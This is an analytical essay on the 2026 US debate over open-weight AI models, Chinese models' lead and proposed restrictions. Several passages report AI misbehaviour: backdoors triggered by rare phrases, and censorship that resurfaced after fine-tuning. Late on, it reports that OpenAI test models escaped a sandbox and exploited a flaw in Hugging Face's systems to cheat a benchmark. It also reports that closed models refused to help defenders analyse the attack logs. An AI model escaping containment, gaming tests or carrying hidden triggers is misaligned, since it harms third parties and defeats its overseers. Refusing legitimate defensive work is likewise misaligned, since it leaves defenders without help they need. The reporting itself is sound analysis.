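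China's lead is only in open models, and the best closed models are still American. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates of how far open models trail closed ones as of September. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one score, puts the average gap at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. In the report's survey, 79% of developers adding AI to their products used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models had them running in finished products, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

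### Values in the weights

In a16z's February 2026 podcast *Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Jeetu Patel of Cisco discussed who would run the world's AI. a16z introduced the conversation by saying that "the world will run on one system or the other", with the values built into that system. Rampell had already given examples of what might depend on the outcome, such as how a model answers when asked what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

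Chinese models express the Communist Party's positions. The Action Plan had called for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test for this, and in September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it tested.

Those values may not be fixed. In February 2025, less than a month after R1 came out, the American search company Perplexity released a version without the censorship, called R1 1776. Its staff had listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, gathered 40,000 prompts about them and fine-tuned R1 to answer properly. In Perplexity's tests, the new model answered questions on the censored topics and reasoned as well as the original.

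Perplexity's removal of the censorship may not be complete. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. They tried it on a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found that this American model had picked up Chinese censorship. Perplexity's decensored version of it stayed uncensored in their tests. But they could bring the party's answers back in a compressed copy, whose weights had been rounded to save memory. Perplexity's fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the censorship without removing it.

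Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that R1 normally wrote insecure code 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial plant in Tibet. A developer who tested only the model's answers about Tiananmen would miss this problem. CrowdStrike suspected it was an unintended effect of training, not sabotage.

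Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to find. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, a 2026 paper by Sequoia Capital partners Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, points out that access to a model's weights isn't enough to prove that it has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase. Meyer and Buhler don't allege that any Chinese model has one. They consider the risk acceptable for many consumer products but unacceptable for defence or critical infrastructure, a more useful distinction than Andreessen's two worlds.

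How much the models' values affect ordinary users depends on how often those values come up. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 33% of the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, and programming and technology 39%. Few of those requests can have touched on Chinese history. The values are likely to have the most influence where people ask a chatbot about the world and nobody has modified the underlying model, which may be more common with a cheap app in a small country than with an American start-up's product.

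### How long a default lasts

If developers can change models easily, leading today gives a supplier little lasting power. Developers on OpenRouter switch constantly. Meta had 37.4% of the open-model tokens there in January 2025 and none by August, according to Lambert and Brand. The phone maker Xiaomi went from nothing to 27.2% within about a month of releasing a model in December. Charts by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz show DeepSeek's early lead passing to two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot, and then to others. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this switching to "low switching friction".

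Most of this switching was from one Chinese model to another, which might suggest that Chinese models would remain the default, but good American models also did well. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model in years. Six months after release, it had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model of its size had at the same age. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also started strongly in 2026. Midha's wave therefore arrived to some extent, although the newer American developers together had only about 56 million downloads, compared with Qwen's 942 million.

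There is some evidence of lock-in. Aubakirova and colleagues found that when a model is the first to solve a customer's problem, the customer tends to stay. About 40% of the early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among users who joined later. Both models are closed, however, and DeepSeek never built up such a stable group of users. People who fine-tune a model switch more slowly than those who only send it requests, because they have to repeat their training on the new model. Llama still had about 10% of new fine-tunes after a year with few releases.

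Llama is the best test of the third claim. It is American, and in 2024 it was the default layer or close to it. It lost that position in little more than a year because better models came out, and Qwen could lose it the same way.

Meyer and Buhler describe how companies can depend on Chinese models without being locked in to them. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it forever, but it will want the next one, and somebody in China decides whether to publish it. They cite a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models. Such a limit would affect the coding company Cursor, which a developer discovered in March 2026 had built its main model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Tunguz, 2026). Cursor's product would keep working, but rivals with newer models would soon overtake it.

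### Why China took the lead

According to Ramaswamy and Perault, sceptical talk in Washington and California "likely cast a shadow" over open development in 2023 and 2024, which led developers to choose closed models and helped China to lead. They name no developer who made that choice. A few months earlier, a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) had made a stronger claim, referring to "the regulatory fear that killed American open-source development" and saying that American companies had "gone silent" after Llama 3. But Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all released open models that year.

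The timing doesn't support the claim much either. American open models were ahead when talk of restrictions was at its peak. Meta's share of new fine-tunes peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month California's legislature passed SB 1047. China's best open model overtook America's that December, on a site where people compare anonymous answers, after the governor had vetoed the bill and the NTIA had advised against restrictions. The gap in downloads then grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, under an administration that openly encouraged American open models.

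Companies plan models a year or more ahead, so a regulatory scare in 2024 could have stopped a model that would have come out in 2025. It could also have deterred small developers whom nobody would ever hear about. But Meta, the biggest American developer of open models, kept releasing them, and its problem was that few people wanted Llama 4. OpenAI had kept its main models closed since 2020, long before anyone proposed licensing them. After R1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, which sounds more like regret over the company's own choice than relief that a threat had passed.

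Money explains more of this, since giving weights away doesn't pay for training. Dotan (2026) reports that Meta pulled back from open models and that doubts about the business model deterred other American labs. American investors had meanwhile backed closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), and cheap open models threaten the returns on that money.

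Chinese companies had different incentives, which did not depend on what American legislators were saying. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a free model can bring it paying customers. Foreign companies that would never send their data to a server in China may be willing to run Chinese weights on their own servers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff. R1's success then persuaded other companies to release open models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes some Chinese companies "changing course entirely" to do so.

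Meyer and Buhler add a legal explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American companies mostly have to obey. Meyer and Buhler say that Chinese companies allegedly do it anyway and publish the resulting weights, which Americans may then lawfully learn from. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text from Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Meyer and Buhler accept that Chinese labs also have excellent researchers and strong models of their own. Distillation is a plausible part of the explanation, but they don't measure how much it contributes.

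Meyer and Buhler propose that closed labs sell training rights to vetted Western companies, some time after each model's release and without the most dangerous biological and cyber abilities. If the labs won't, the government could eventually make it a condition of large federal contracts. This goes further than a16z's proposals, because it would put pressure on closed developers instead of only helping open ones. It also brings back the question that Ben Thompson put to Andreessen in 2023, because buyers could publish the models they train this way, and Chinese companies could download them too.

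## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open models

In 2023 critics worried that China would use American open models, but by July 2026 officials in Washington were discussing how to stop Americans from using Chinese ones. a16z joined the campaign against restrictions, although its partners had spent the spring warning about dependence on Chinese models.

### From Fable 5 to Kimi K3

The summer's events began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both of which were closed. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique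 amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that access returned on 1 July and that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

The order worked only because Anthropic held the weights. Officials could not have switched off a model that customers had already downloaded, which is a point in favour of closed models for anyone worried about misuse. But companies that relied on Fable lost it without warning on a Friday evening, which gave them a new reason to want a model that nobody else could turn off.

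On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which creates the part of a website that users see, and that it outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on text while costing 40% less. The headline was somewhat overstated, as Quartz (2026) reported that Moonshot itself put K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in overall capability. British and American government testers found its cyber abilities well below those of other frontier models.

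Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so most users would have to rent access to K3 from a company with enough chips to run it.

Most commentators took K3 as confirmation of their existing views. David Sacks, a venture investor and former Trump AI czar who still advised the White House, saw it as a warning against regulation. According to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy.

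Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote on 22 July, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot denied it. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge and argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

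Fable came out in June, became unavailable on the 12th and returned on 1 July, so the public had access to it for less than four weeks before K3 appeared. In that time Moonshot could have collected plenty of Fable's answers for the last stages of training, but it could hardly have built all of K3 from them. It might have distilled older Anthropic models for longer, but that would be a different accusation.

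### Ways to limit Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had considered in 2025 and that might now return:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese labs on its Entity List, so that Americans would need a licence to deal with them.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese models.
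- The president could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains to restrict the models.

Officials who wanted light regulation had blocked all of these. But Sriram Krishnan, the former a16z partner, had since left the White House, and the officials most worried about national security had become more vocal.

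None of the four is an outright ban, but the hosting rule would come close because, as Sequoia's partners had pointed out, no host can honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The Entity List is less direct because it mainly controls what Americans supply to a foreign company. It would not clearly forbid anyone to run weights they had already downloaded, but a source told Axios that it would effectively cut off access, and nervous company lawyers might bring that about. In June an official panel had already approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

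### The letter of 24 July

Two days after Kratsios's accusation, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft helped organise. a16z, Y Combinator, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face signed it. Google and OpenAI signed the next day. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

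The signatories first argue that most tasks don't need the best model, so a hospital or factory should be able to run a small specialised one cheaply and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. They also argue that open weights create competition among cloud companies as well as developers. Any cloud company can host the same weights, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can move the model to another.

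They also argue that customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and any improvements they make, and aren't tied to one supplier. Fable's disappearance shortly before was a good example of this, but the letter doesn't mention it. Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models, and thought the concern was reasonable after what had happened to Fable.

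On security, the signatories say that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models that they can run and test themselves. They add that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The drafters of California's SB 1047 had tried to address this problem two years earlier. The signatories propose avoiding prohibition and tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

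That argument may hold for cyberattacks, where a small incident can reveal a flaw and defenders can patch it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, which the letter doesn't discuss. The first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe, and giving every hospital the same model would not quickly produce a vaccine.

The letter's position on distillation is close to the White House's. The signatories defend it as a common technique and accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. Kratsios had praised "legitimate" distillation and condemned the covert, industrial kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The signatories wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was threatening sanctions and placement on the Entity List, though a sanction against one company that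 had demonstrably broken the law would arguably be targeted too.

The letter never mentions China. Nearly all its arguments apply to K3 as well as to American models, since K3 is cheap and its buyers can choose who hosts it. The exception is the title's claim about American leadership. A factory in Ohio may become more productive by running K3, but that doesn't make American developers leaders. Leaving China out made it possible for companies that compete with Chinese models to sign alongside companies that build on them.

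A second group, made up of nearly 200 companies including Y Combinator, was blunter. It told Trump that banning Chinese open models would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. Whether a ban would kill a start-up depends on which model the company uses. Tunguz calculated that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but that DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly 90% cheaper. A start-up using the median model could probably survive a ban, but one that ran everything on DeepSeek V4 Flash might not, because it would pay about ten times as much if it had to move to GPT-5.2.

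### Gurley, Horowitz and a16z's difficulty

Bill Gurley, who backed Uber as a venture investor at Benchmark, defended Chinese open models more directly than the letter did. In a Washington Post article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable*, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations near $1 trillion that depended on the promise of very high profit margins, and that free models threatened those margins. He wrote that companies had been giving software away as a business strategy for three decades, so treating open models as a danger to license and contain was "a category error".

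Gurley is right that publishing a model's weights is an ordinary competitive strategy. Moonshot has a practical reason to do it, because demand for K3 overwhelmed its computers within three days and it had to stop taking subscriptions. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that published weights let other companies supply the computing. But a product can be ordinary competition and still be dangerous, which is why cheap imported cars have to meet safety standards.

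Horowitz gave an interview on 26 July about what a16z called the "growing push to restrict open models". According to the firm's summary, he argued that open source was critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate AI. In April he had focused on America's dependence on DeepSeek, but by July he seems to have been most worried about dependence on American labs.

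A person can consistently call reliance on Chinese models dangerous and still oppose a ban. They may think that the harm from reliance builds up slowly, that a ban would do damage immediately, and that better American open models would make both unnecessary. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, also wanted the United States to enable open alternatives and expected the frontier labs to be fine.

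One weakness of this position is that the American developers who are supposed to supply those alternatives must compete with Chinese models that are free to download. Restricting the Chinese models might help these developers, much as a tariff helps a young industry, if their own models were good enough to replace them. In July Axios judged American alternatives "limited at best", so a ban then would probably have sent most customers to OpenAI or Anthropic instead. If American open models improve, the competition argument against a ban gets weaker.

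a16z also has money in companies on the wrong side of its own warning. It was an early investor in Cursor, which had built its main model on Kimi K2.5. That doesn't refute the warning, but it does suggest that good judges of technology found the risk worth taking for a commercial product.

### What cannot be recalled

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports Nvidia's reply that people can misuse closed models too. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can then step in. A better reply is that if K3 is well behind other models at cyberattacks, releasing it now adds less risk than its coding scores suggest. That reply will get weaker as open models improve, which is what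 Amodei is worried about.

Even if Amodei is entirely right, the United States should not necessarily ban Chinese models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that everyone else in the world could still download them. An American ban could reduce dependence on China and exposure to backdoors, but it would not stop criminals abroad from using the models. Keeping dangerous Chinese weights off the internet would require Beijing's cooperation, and the same commentary warns that a crackdown could undo progress in US-China talks on AI safety.

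An accident in July supported arguments on both sides. Unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and used a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's live systems in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but the models refused on security grounds. The staff then used models they could run themselves, including GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu.

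This was a nearly ideal example for the letter's signatories. A filter that blocks investigators as well as intruders is a handicap in an emergency, and a downloaded model avoids it. But a closed lab could also fix the problem by giving vetted defenders a version with looser safeguards, as Anthropic already did with Mythos. The staff also needed only a capable model that they could run, which didn't have to be Chinese.

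It is harder to tell which side the intrusion itself supports. The models used in the attack were closed, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the harm. But OpenAI could stop its own test, whereas if it had published the weights, anyone could have repeated the attack and OpenAI could not have stopped them.

### Who pays for free models

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected on economic grounds. He wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He presumably meant that if somebody gave away a model nearly as good as the frontier ones, prices would fall towards the cost of running it, and nobody would earn back the extremely high cost of training frontier models. Private investors would then stop paying, and governments would have to fund AI and decide what it is for.

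Distillation would make the problem worse, because the free model would be built partly on work the closed lab had paid for. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) thought that self-interest on every side had kept such questions out of the debate.

Tunguz granted that open models had never taken a clear lead and might simply copy closed ones. He doubted that this would slow innovation, since competition usually speeds it up. OpenAI had halved the cost of running its models, and Moonshot had introduced a new design for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. He also noted that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter. So as of mid-2026, labs could still charge for models better than the free ones. Ball's fear could still come true if open developers caught up so quickly that a closed lab could charge for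 its lead for only a few weeks. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, within days of his post.

### Interests on both sides

Almost everyone in this dispute stood to gain if their side won. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* listed similar interests among the signatories: Dell sells the machines, Hugging Face hosts the files, and software companies such as Box and Replit want cheaper models to build on. Gurley told Dotan, "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen."

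Closed labs would gain from restrictions, because Chinese models limit what the labs can charge. Sacks accused them of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", and an anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months the leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had not been involved in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models.

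a16z's interests are mixed. It has invested in open developers such as Mistral and in start-ups that want cheap models, but it also holds shares in OpenAI. It is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political committee that supporters launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Brockman is another of the committee's main funders, so its money doesn't simply line up open developers against closed ones.

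The firm was also close to the White House. Besides Krishnan's time there, Sacks had appeared on its podcast in November 2025, while he was AI czar. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) advertised the episode as explaining why open source was "America's secret weapon". These ties help explain why officials heard the argument so often, but they are little evidence of whether officials were right to accept it.

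The parties' interests matter most when outsiders can't check their claims. Start-ups know best whether they could survive a ban, but they have strong reason to exaggerate the harm. Anthropic has the records of who queried its models, but it benefits if the government punishes a rival. Released weights can't be recalled regardless of anyone's motives, and Amodei and the letter's signatories both accept this.

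### What the government did

In August the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Companies could volunteer closed models for government review before release, and the framework stated that it did not restrict open models after their release. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models in general, which would include Chinese ones.

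The exemption was a smaller victory for a16z's side than it looks, because the scheme was voluntary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposed testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and making access to the American market depend on the result. This might be practical for a model as large as K3, since regulators could deal with the few companies able to host it, but small models that people run on their own machines would escape such controls.

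Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by 15 October the government had neither put the Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation nor banned their models generally. Anthropic said it had meanwhile cut by 90 to 99% the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from its models, and Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

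Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill of 1 October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions such as security research. The Senate's draft defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department. It would also cover models "substantially derived" from them by fine-tuning or distillation, so Cursor probably could not sell the Pentagon a product built on Kimi. Sequoia's partners had made much the same distinction between consumer products and defence.

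American developers were also producing more of the alternatives that a16z wanted. In early October the start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. It uses 23 billion of them at a time to keep running costs down. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in the company.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, for example by renting them in data centres abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule makes it harder for Chinese labs to train their next models, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading whatever those labs publish.
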